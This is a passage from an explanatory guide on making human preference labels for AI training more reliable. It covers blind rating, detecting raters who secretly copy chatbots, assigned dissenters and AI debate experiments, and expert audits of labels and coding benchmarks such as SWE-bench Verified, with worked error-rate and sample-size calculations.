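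Keeping both judgments also lets the developer measure how much influence the draft has. Psychologists use a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (draft − first rating)

The weight a rater gives a draft is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. If she first gives −1 on HelpSteer3's scale, the draft rating is +2, and she changes hers to +1, the weight is 2/3, because she moved two of the three points towards the draft. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. A team that moves 80% of the way, including on items where the draft is wrong, is mostly copying.

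The language-learning company Duolingo shows model output to a reviewer, not to the original rater. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how trained annotators first judged what short sentences imply about the speaker, such as whether she is a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which a model disagreed, along with some random ones, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

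Models still had some influence on the process. Gao and colleagues had used GPT-4o to help find patterns for the guideline, which human experts then edited. They also used the guideline to build the prompts for the checking models. If the guideline contained a mistake, annotators and models could both follow it, and no disagreement would appear.

The developer can also show drafts to a random subset of raters. Comparing how often the two groups agree with the draft measures its influence, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Fewer than half of the raters on each item should see the draft, so that those raters cannot form a majority by themselves.

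Finally, the model can act as another rater whose verdict the human raters don't see. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict when it was confident and used the majority vote of unaided people for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for people alone. The figure rose to 91.3% when people were given evidence, but that was in a later round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

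The next table applies these procedures to the invented draft, which is wrong on 12% of items and which raters accept without checking half the time. The first results column is for five raters with independent errors. The second is for the invented team from earlier sections, whose guideline misleads all five raters on the same 10% of items. In the last row, someone settles every disagreement between the blind vote and the draft, and is right 80% of the time.

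| Procedure | Wrong labels, independent raters | Wrong labels, misleading guideline |
|---|---|---|
| All five see the draft | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| All five are blind | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Two of the five see the draft | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| All five are blind, and a resolver settles disagreements with the draft | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Blind rating does little for the team with the misleading guideline, because the guideline still misleads everyone. The hidden draft helps this team most, since it differs from their ratings on most of the items they all get wrong. But a model trained on labels that followed the same guideline would make the same mistakes, and those items would never reach the resolver.

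### Raters who secretly consult a chatbot

Removing model drafts from the interface doesn't guarantee that raters work without them, because a rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. If several raters use the same chatbot, its mistakes become shared errors, and the developer doesn't know that they saw a draft.

Nobody seems to have measured how often preference raters do this. The closest figures come from tasks in which people write text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. This figure counts researchers who noticed the problem, so it is weak evidence of how many workers cause it. Experienced researchers reported it more often, which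 suggests that others had missed it. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two estimates of how many workers use language models. In a 2023 study, an estimated 30–40% used them to produce text, and in a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used one for open-ended questions. Raters who only click on the better answer have less to gain from a language model, because clicking is quick. But some projects, including HelpSteer3, also ask for a written justification, and a rater who has a chatbot write it will also see the chatbot's opinion of the answers.

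If raters in the first column of the table copied a chatbot on 34% of items, and the chatbot was as accurate as the invented draft, the supposedly blind vote would be wrong on about 7.0% of items. That is roughly midway between the error rates for truly blind rating (5.8%) and rating with an open draft (8.9%).

The usual signs that a worker used a chatbot work best on text, since multiple-choice ratings have no writing style to check. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed the problem, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, 64% unusually fast work and 32% very similar answers from different workers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice tasks that accounts for the chatbot's own answers when comparing workers. On items where the chatbot prefers the first answer, two raters who always copy it will both choose the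 first answer every time, so knowing one rater's choices doesn't help predict the other's. Two people who read the answers will sometimes reject the chatbot's choice, and they will tend to do so on the same items.

The method needs answers from the chatbot that raters use, or a similar one. It also can't distinguish good judgment from a shared bad habit, because raters who follow the same misleading guideline will also agree with each other and differ from the chatbot.

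Developers can make it harder for raters to copy items into a chatbot. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents (programs that can complete online tasks for people) and flagged anyone who copied an item's text. A rater could still photograph the screen with a phone. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that telling people not to use chatbots may give some of them the idea.

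A more direct test uses items with known answers that popular chatbots get wrong. Out of 20 such items, an honest rater with a 20% error rate will miss about 4, while one who copies a chatbot half the time will miss about 12. The developer should first check that careful people usually get these items right, since people may make the same mistakes as chatbots.

### What it costs

Blind rating gives up any time that drafts would have saved, which may not be much. In Riley and colleagues' study, translators worked 12% faster with automatic marks in Chinese to English and 2% faster in English to German. If five people rated each of 10,000 items and each rating took five minutes, the work would take about 4,170 hours. Savings of 12% and 2% would then be about 500 hours and 80 hours.

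Blind raters may also miss errors that a draft would have marked. One remedy, which takes extra time, is to have raters review their own work. When translators revised their own marks, they marked 30% to 41% more errors. Their agreement with a separate group improved less than when they revised a colleague's marks, but raters who review their own work can't pick up anyone else's mistakes.

Resolving disagreements also takes time. In the English screening data, blind second readers disagreed with the first reader on 3.57% of women, compared with 3.37% for second readers who weren't blind, which adds only two cases per 1,000 to the arbitrators' work. Rating projects would probably see a larger increase, because raters disagree much more often than radiologists do. In the invented example with a hidden draft, the resolver settles 16% to 20% of items. At 15 minutes per disagreement, that would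 take her 410 to 510 hours for a set of 10,000 items.

Blind-first rating adds a second decision, made after the rater sees the model's draft. If raters spend one minute on this decision for every item, the project needs about 830 more hours, a 20% increase. Showing the draft only to raters who disagree with it cuts the extra time to about 230 hours. But then every revision moves a rating towards the draft, and raters who made the same mistake as the model never reconsider their ratings. The developer should therefore take its majority vote from the first ratings and use the revisions to decide which items to check.

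## Raters assigned to disagree

Blind rating stops raters from copying a draft or each other, but five blind raters can still follow the same misleading example in a guideline, and then nobody objects. A developer can arrange for somebody to object. People often confuse three ways of doing this:

- A contrarian rater opposes the expected or majority answer, and the pipeline counts her vote with the others.
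- A challenger doesn't vote. She argues against the leading label, and someone else decides whether to change it.
- A recruited dissenter already holds a different view, and the developer asks only for her honest judgment.

### Counting a contrarian's vote

If five independent raters are each right on 80% of items, their majority is right on 94.2%. If one of them becomes a contrarian who reports the opposite of her honest judgment, she is right on only 20% of items, and the majority's accuracy falls to 85.0%. At least three of the other four are right on 81.9% of items, so her vote doesn't matter there. On another 15.4% the four split evenly, so her vote decides, and it is right one time in five.

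If the developer knows who the contrarian is, it can invert her vote and get back to 94.2%, but then it gains nothing from paying her to reverse her answers. If she drops the role on half the items, perhaps because she dislikes endorsing answers she thinks are wrong, her vote carries no information, whether or not the developer inverts it.

The rater assigned to disagree doesn't help the hypothetical team whose guideline misleads every rater on the same 10% of items, either. She gives the right answer on those items, but the other four raters outvote her.

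| Panel | Vote right, independent raters | Vote right, misleading guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary raters | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Four, plus a contrarian whose vote counts | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Four, plus a contrarian whose vote the developer inverts | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Four, with ties settled by a coin | 89.6% | 86.9% |

The last row also describes a contrarian who sees the other four votes and votes against the majority. She can turn a three-to-one vote into three to two, but she can't change the winner, and she has no majority to oppose when the four are tied.

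The contrarian makes the team with the misleading guideline look more independent. Her errors fall on items that the others get right, so the average error correlation drops from 0.44 to 0.09, and the effective number of raters given by the formula rises from 1.8 to 3.7. The formula does not account for one of the five raters usually being wrong.

Some raters are contrary without the developer knowing. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated twelve annotators who each judged whether a product belonged in a category. Five were experts who were right 85–97% of the time, five were mediocre (58–72%), and two were adversarial (35–50%). Each of 1,500 items received three, five or seven votes.

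One way to handle such raters is to give more weight to raters who usually agree with the consensus. In the simulation, this did no better than a plain majority vote with three votes per item, and about two percentage points better with seven. With three votes, the consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, so agreement with it didn't identify the adversarial annotators, whose median weight ended at 1.9 out of a maximum of 2.

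With adversarial annotators present, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates from the ratings alone, beat majority vote by six to seven points. Without them it won by 3.0 to 3.5 points, so roughly half of its advantage came from handling the adversaries. But the simulated annotators erred independently, as such methods assume. Among real raters with a shared bias, a lone rater without it could look like an adversary.

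### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have long studied challengers, whom they call devil's advocates, and have often compared them with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her on a low award. In some groups a fourth person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote his arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

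In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) describe an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. The advocate's own opinion was unknown in that study, so they tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. A sincere minority did better than all three, including the advocate who believed what she had been asked to argue.

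Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a sincere challenge frees others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong, because it ends the majority's unanimity.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate.

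*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested whether three-person groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives would keep backing a losing one. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did so less. An assigned role may therefore help a real minority to be heard, even if it can't replace one.

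### When a devil's advocate helped

Devil's advocates seem to be better than no disagreement. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that earlier research had found devil's advocacy better than approaches based on expert advice without conflict. But the technique also makes a group's discussion more orderly, so the improvement may not come from the disagreement itself.

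Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, asked groups to solve a murder mystery in which each member held a clue that the others lacked. In some groups, one member acted as devil's advocate, with instructions to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely, but they had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to piece together.

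The study doesn't show how the advocates achieved this, since nobody observed them. One of the researchers writes in a blog post, *Devil's Advocates* (Roberto, 2012), that in his other work, advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones.

An AI system could take on the role so that no person has to bear the friction. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, write that assigned dissent often becomes fake or isolates the dissenter. They gave 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", a chat in which a language model questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied and found the atmosphere more flexible. When the model also passed on the junior's private objections as its own, juniors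 took part more but felt less safe. The study did not measure whether the groups decided correctly. A junior in an earlier experiment, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), doubted that the model's objections changed the outcome enough to justify the effort.

### Recruiting people who already disagree

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) gives the clearest evidence that sincere disagreement leads to better answers. Groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate was clearly best on the full information, but each member had seen only a part of it that made the other three look better. The researchers formed groups according to the members' first choices.

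| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, all of them wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagreed, one of them right | 62% (26 of 42) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right at the start, because members who disagreed shared more of what they knew. They mentioned 71% of the available information and talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 54% and 15 minutes in groups that agreed. About three quarters of the groups without a correct member still chose wrongly, whereas all 19 groups whose members had seen all the information chose correctly. Giving every rater the same quoted evidence may therefore help more than pairing them with someone who disagrees.

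Raters normally don't talk to each other, so recruited dissenters would help by making shared errors easier to find. Suppose the developer replaces two of the five raters who follow the misleading guideline with two who don't pick up its bias but make random slips just as often. The majority vote is still right on only 89.0% of items, because the other three outvote the newcomers. But on 79% of the misleading items the vote is now three to two, where it used to be unanimous. A checker who reviewed every three-to-two vote would look at 17% of all items, and nearly half of those would be shared errors. If the checker is right four times in five, 94.5% of the final labels are correct.

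The developer can find such people by looking for raters who were right on the pilot items that most of the team got wrong. It should confirm this on fresh items, since a few will have been lucky. The new raters also have to work blind and receive as little as possible of the training that gave the others their habits. None of the studies above tested this kind of recruitment on raters, and the example assumes that the new raters have no blind spot of their own.

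### Two AI debaters and a judge

AI researchers have tested an elaborate form of challenge called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model judges between them. They hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, whether or not it is right.

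Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of reading arguments and asking questions. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o took opposite sides and cited sources. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

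Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges finished at 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. For sceptical judges the gap was smaller (69.0% and 64.3%) and could be due to chance. When judges began with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

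In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three short statements.

| Judges | One adviser, before → after | Two debaters, before → after |
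|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same topics (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

The 16-point gain for people in the second row overstates the benefit of debate, because those judges happened to start lower than the ones who heard a single adviser. The final scores differ by about nine points. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, did worse after either procedure, although the drop after debate could be due to chance. Among the other commercial models, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, when the researchers had not given it a belief about the topic.

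*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to a rating pipeline, though it used no human raters. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. The label could serve as a training reward. Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

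Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing that didn't benefit, the judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A single critique worked as well as a full debate, and the two gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A developer can therefore skip the rebuttals, at least for tasks like these, where a computer can confirm the answer.

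### Fewer errors, but not necessarily independent ones

All three experiments show that debate can make errors less frequent. None of these results shows that the remaining errors became less correlated.

Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and took a majority vote. After debate, the vote was right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61.3% for individual judges in the same pool. If the groups had three members with independent errors, the vote should have been right about 67% of the time. Voting seems to have improved accuracy less than it would have among independent judges, though there were too few groups to be sure.

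Like raters who see the same model draft, judges who read the same debate may make the same mistakes, because a wrong debater who finds a clever argument will mislead many of them. Suppose five independent raters are each right on 80% of items, and reading debates raises their individual accuracy to 85% overall. On the one item in ten where the wrong side argues better, each judge is wrong 70% of the time. The majority vote is then right on 91.1% of items, down from 94.2% without the debates, because the correlation between two judges' errors has risen from zero to 0.26.

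A single critic carries a similar risk. In the pairings that benefited, the judges scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that they mostly adopted its opinion. Five judges who read the same critique would then add little to the critic's score. The developer can reduce the risk by giving each judge a separately written critique, ideally from a different person or model, or by showing the critique to only one judge.

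Letting judges discuss the arguments doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach consensus. Copies in the minority changed their answers much more often than those in the majority. In panels that didn't have to agree, they abandoned right answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%). Discussion improved accuracy only in seven-member panels of different models with different assigned personalities, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the personalities caused the improvement.

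### When challenges do more harm than good

Most labels are right, so most challenges will be to right labels. In the invented team with the misleading guideline, the majority is right on 89% of items and wrong on 11%. If a decider accepts 60% of the challenges to wrong labels, she corrects 6.6% of all items. If she also accepts 10% of the challenges to right labels, she makes another 8.9% wrong, and the labels get worse overall. To break even, she must be about eight times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one.

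The judges in the COVID-19 study were far from that. Among those who were moderately confident at first, debate led 50% of the wrong ones to correct themselves and 20% of the right ones to switch to the wrong answer. At those rates, debate improves labels only if fewer than about 71% of judges start out right. The threshold was about the same for very confident judges and 84% for those with little confidence. The claims were hard, and people may be harder to mislead on ordinary items. Still, an experiment on judges who start out 63% accurate doesn't show that challenges would help a team that is already right 90% of the time.

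To make changed labels more likely to be right, the developer can require the challenger to make a claim that someone can check, such as "the second answer gives the wrong dose", and let the decider change a label only if the claim holds up. This works for facts, arithmetic and missed instructions. When the answers are condolence letters, the decider has little to check, so a persuasive challenger could overturn good labels.

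### Running the challenges

The procedure starts after the blind ratings are in:

1. The developer picks items to challenge at random, plus extra items on which the raters were unanimous.
2. The challenger receives the prompt, both answers, the leading label and the short statement of what the project wants from an answer. She doesn't see the raters' guideline, which could give her the same blind spot.
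3. She writes one specific objection, or passes if she can't find one.
4. A decider who didn't rate the item records her own judgment, then reads the objection, checks it and settles the label.
5. The developer keeps the original label, the objection and the decision, and rotates the challenger's job so that nobody becomes the person who always complains.

Raters who share an error can agree on the wrong label. In the invented team, 16.7% of unanimous labels are wrong, compared with about 2.6% of the labels on which raters split. A project that sends only contested items to a challenger would therefore miss nearly all the mistakes the design is supposed to find.

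A challenge takes about as long as another rating, and someone must also decide each objection. Challenging all 10,000 items in the earlier example would add about 830 hours to the 4,170 hours of rating. If challengers object to a fifth of the items and each decision takes 15 minutes, the decisions would add another 500 hours, bringing the total increase to 32%. Challenging a random fifth of the items instead would add about 6%, but the developer would correct only the errors in that fifth and would have to use them to fix the guideline. Debate takes even more time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so five judges per item would need more than 9,000 hours. Specialists could also act as challengers, at a higher hourly rate.

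Challengers who have to object all day may start doing it by rote. Signs of this include repeating the same objection on item after item ("could be more concise"), never passing, and filing objections faster than anyone could read the two answers. A quota of objections makes this worse. The decider can also start accepting or rejecting every objection without checking it. The developer can catch both problems by mixing in known-answer items, some with a wrong leading label and some with a right one, and counting how often the process overturns each kind. If the two rates are close, the challenges are no longer helping to separate wrong labels from right ones, and the developer should drop them or replace the people involved.

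## Expert audits of a sample of labels

In an expert audit, specialists rate a sample of items from scratch, and the developer compares their labels with the main raters' labels. A challenger instead sees the leading label and looks for a flaw in it.

An audit can reveal errors the main raters share, because the specialists learned to judge somewhere else and probably make different mistakes, though it doesn't make the main raters more independent. If five raters all choose a padded answer because of the examples in their guideline, a pharmacist who has never read the guideline will often choose the other answer. The developer can count how often this happens, then remove the cause or correct the figures it calculated from the raters' labels.

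### Running an audit

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a small audit of this kind. Crowdworkers had labelled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. An expert who had not seen their labels then labelled 120 of the 1,200 comments that at least three crowdworkers had judged, and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. With so few items, the share of all the majority labels that the expert would dispute could be from about 7% to 19%.

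A project that compares answers could proceed like this:

1. The developer draws items at random from all the finished labels, including the ones that look settled.
2. An expert rates them using the short statement of what the project wants from an answer. She doesn't see the raters' labels, because she might go along with them.
3. A second expert separately rates part of the sample, say 100 items.
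4. Where an expert and the raters differ, someone reads both sides' reasons and records the cause.
5. The developer fixes the guideline or corrects its estimates, then draws a fresh sample to check the result.

Hakimi and colleagues used only one expert, so nobody can tell how many of the disputed labels were the expert's own mistakes. An audit also can't expose a mistake in the questions if the expert has to answer the same ones. Like the crowdworkers, the expert was asked whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The second question counts blaming immigrants for economic problems as negative, so a crowdworker or expert who considered a comment about rents to be ordinary criticism of policy had no way to say so.

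### How many items to audit

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n labels includes no wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label.

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample. To get within d of the true rate 95% of the time, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

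For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385 items.

| Labels that are wrong | Items for a 95% chance of meeting one | Items to estimate the rate within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 203 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 29 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 14 | 683 | 6,147 |

The size of the dataset hardly affects the required sample size when the sample is a small part of the dataset. The required sample falls only from 385 to 371 for a dataset of 10,000 items, and it stays at 385 for a million items.

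A sample of 59 labels is mainly useful when the expert finds no errors, because the error rate is then probably below 5%. If the expert finds one error, the developer learns very little. Even the larger sample can miss rare problems. If raters misjudge questions about drug interactions, and these make up 0.5% of items, there is a 15% chance that 385 random items include none of them.

### Why the sample must include unanimous labels

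Sending experts only the items on which raters disagree, because those look the most doubtful, can miss most of the wrong labels. As the previous section showed for challenges, the invented team with the misleading guideline makes most of its mistakes unanimously. Its raters disagree on about 4,000 of 10,000 items, and those include only about 100 of its 1,100 wrong labels.

If an expert re-rated every item on which the raters disagreed, at 15 minutes each, she would work for 1,000 hours and correct less than a tenth of the wrong labels. She would also measure an error rate of 2.6%, when the true rate is 11.0%. If she re-rated a random sample of 385 items instead, she would work for 96 hours and find about 42 wrong labels, 39 of them on items where the raters all agreed.

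Unanimous labels aren't always this bad. In the TikTok audit, the expert agreed with 96.3% of the crowdworkers' unanimous labels, so most of the labels the expert disputed were probably ones on which the crowdworkers had split. In Jha's study, experts disagreed with unanimous crowdworkers more often, on 9.2% of the items that both experts agreed about.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI models that write code. Its problems come from public software projects in which a user reported a fault and a programmer fixed it and wrote tests to check the fix. A model receives the report and has to write its own fix, which counts as correct if it passes the tests. The tests therefore serve as labels, although they are not human ratings.

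According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 experienced developers screened 1,699 of these problems, with three people reviewing each one. They rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its report was and on how likely its tests were to reject correct solutions. OpenAI dropped any problem that got a 2 or 3 from even one reviewer. This and other checks removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest.

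OpenAI went back to these problems in February 2026. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. At least 59.4% had serious flaws:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular details of the code, such as a function name that the report never mentions.
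- 18.8% had tests for features that the report didn't ask for.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

A developer who audited only disagreements would have found none of these, because all three original reviewers had passed them. The reviewers had the same training and instructions, which may have given them the same blind spot. But an overly strict test is also hard to notice until a correct solution fails it, and the later engineers were looking at problems that a strong model kept failing.

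OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is the true rate only if the other 362 are all sound. The true rate could be higher, since a test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem easier, and such a problem would rarely be among o3's failures. Models had also seen some of the solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so an unfair test doesn't always make a model fail.

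OpenAI could have estimated the overall rate of flawed problems by also auditing a random sample of the other 362. If engineers had reviewed 59 of them and found no flaws, fewer than about 5% of the 362 would probably be flawed, which would put the overall rate between 16% and 20%.

The company later audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. In the audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgment before they saw the software's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark). AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). Neither count includes broken tasks among the 445 that the software didn't flag.

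A participant in the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports checking the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This may be compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions. The three results show how much an error rate can depend on who does the audit and what they count as an error.

### Auditing some labels more than others

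A developer can concentrate on suspicious labels and still estimate the overall error rate if every label has a known chance of being sampled. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, sampled this way from Anthropic-HH, a widely used public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They had eight reward models score each pair of answers and grouped the pairs by how many models agreed with the human label. Three people then rated 40 pairs from each group.

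A quarter of this sample came from labels that all eight models rejected, although these made up 7.1% of the dataset. To estimate the overall error rate, a developer would weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset. The example below uses invented error rates.

| Models that agreed with the label | Share of the dataset | Wrong labels in the sample (invented) |
|---|---|---|
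| None | 7.1% | 60% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 30% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 10% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 5% |

The unweighted average of the four error rates is 26%, but the weighted average is 15%. The last group needs an audit too, because reward models trained on ratings from people who prefer long answers would not flag labels with the same bias.

### Finding the cause of each error

An audit of 385 items corrects only about 42 of the invented team's 1,100 wrong labels. To correct more, the developer has to find out why those labels were wrong and recheck similar items. The number of raters who made a mistake is a clue to its cause. If the invented raters each slip independently on 11.1% of the ordinary items, all five slip on the same item about once in 59,000 items. When all five are wrong, the developer should therefore look for a shared cause.

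| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline misleads raters | Raters are unanimous and their justifications follow the same rule or example | Change the rule or example and relabel similar items |
| Raters lack knowledge | The expert points to a fact that raters would not know | Send such items to specialists |
| Raters slip | The wrong answer wins by a single vote | Add a rater, or accept the error |
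| Both answers are acceptable, or the project's aims are unclear | The two experts also disagree | Allow ties or clarify the statement |
| The expert is wrong | The second expert sides with the raters | Keep the label |

Yeh and colleagues asked their three annotators to explain each label, and let them answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers then examined the labels that all eight models and most of the annotators had reversed. In 64% of these cases, the original rater had made a plain mistake. One rater, for example, had preferred an answer suggesting board games when the user had already mentioned them and wanted other ideas. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, plain mistakes explained only 2% of the cases. Most of the rest reflected differences in taste, criteria or standards.

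On a rating scale, the size of an error can also hint at its cause. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, separate labels that are one step off, which often reflect a fuzzy boundary, from labels that are two or more steps off, which suggest that someone misunderstood the concept. To estimate how much of a language model's error came from ambiguity in the task, they had two new people label the same items. If the model is one step off on 20% of items and the people on 10%, the method attributes 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the model's errors to the task.

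A developer could apply the same calculation to its raters, with a second expert in place of the fresh people. But Xu and colleagues gave their fresh pair the model's instructions, so the method would count any mistake in those instructions as ambiguity in the task. The expert should therefore work from the short statement, not the guideline.

Once the developer knows the cause, replacing a misleading example is usually better than adding another page of rules. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) cites research which found that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. A second audit of 385 items can then show whether the change worked, if the improvement is large. It would clearly detect a drop in the error rate from 11% to 5%, but probably not a drop to 9%.

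### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

A developer who needs only an overall figure, such as how often a new model's answers beat the old model's, can correct that figure without correcting individual labels. Suppose raters compare the two models on 10,000 items and choose the new one 62% of the time. The new model writes longer answers and the raters tend to favour length, so some of these wins are undeserved. Experts then rate 400 of the items, drawn at random. On those 400, the raters chose the new model 244 times (61%) and the experts chose it 212 times (53%).

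The corrected estimate is the raters' average over all items, plus the average of (expert label − rater label) over the audited ones:

1. Count a win for the new model as 1 and a loss as 0. The raters' average over all 10,000 items is 0.62.
2. On the audited items, the experts reversed 40 of the raters' verdicts for the new model and 8 of their verdicts for the old one. The average difference is (8 − 40)/400, or −0.08.
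3. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

The three ways of estimating the result lead to different conclusions about the new model:

| Method | New model preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rater labels only | 62% | 61% to 63% |
| 400 expert labels only | 53% | 48% to 58% |
| Both, with the correction | 54% | 51% to 57% |

The raters' interval is narrow, but their shared length habit shifts it away from the true value. The expert labels alone can't establish that the new model is better. The combined estimate only just does, with about the same precision as 800 expert labels.

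*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for cases where a machine-learning model supplies the cheap labels. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the model works, so a developer can use crowd ratings instead. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that for averages the method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

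Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, arrives at the same place by adjusting individual labels:

corrected label = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) / chance of being audited

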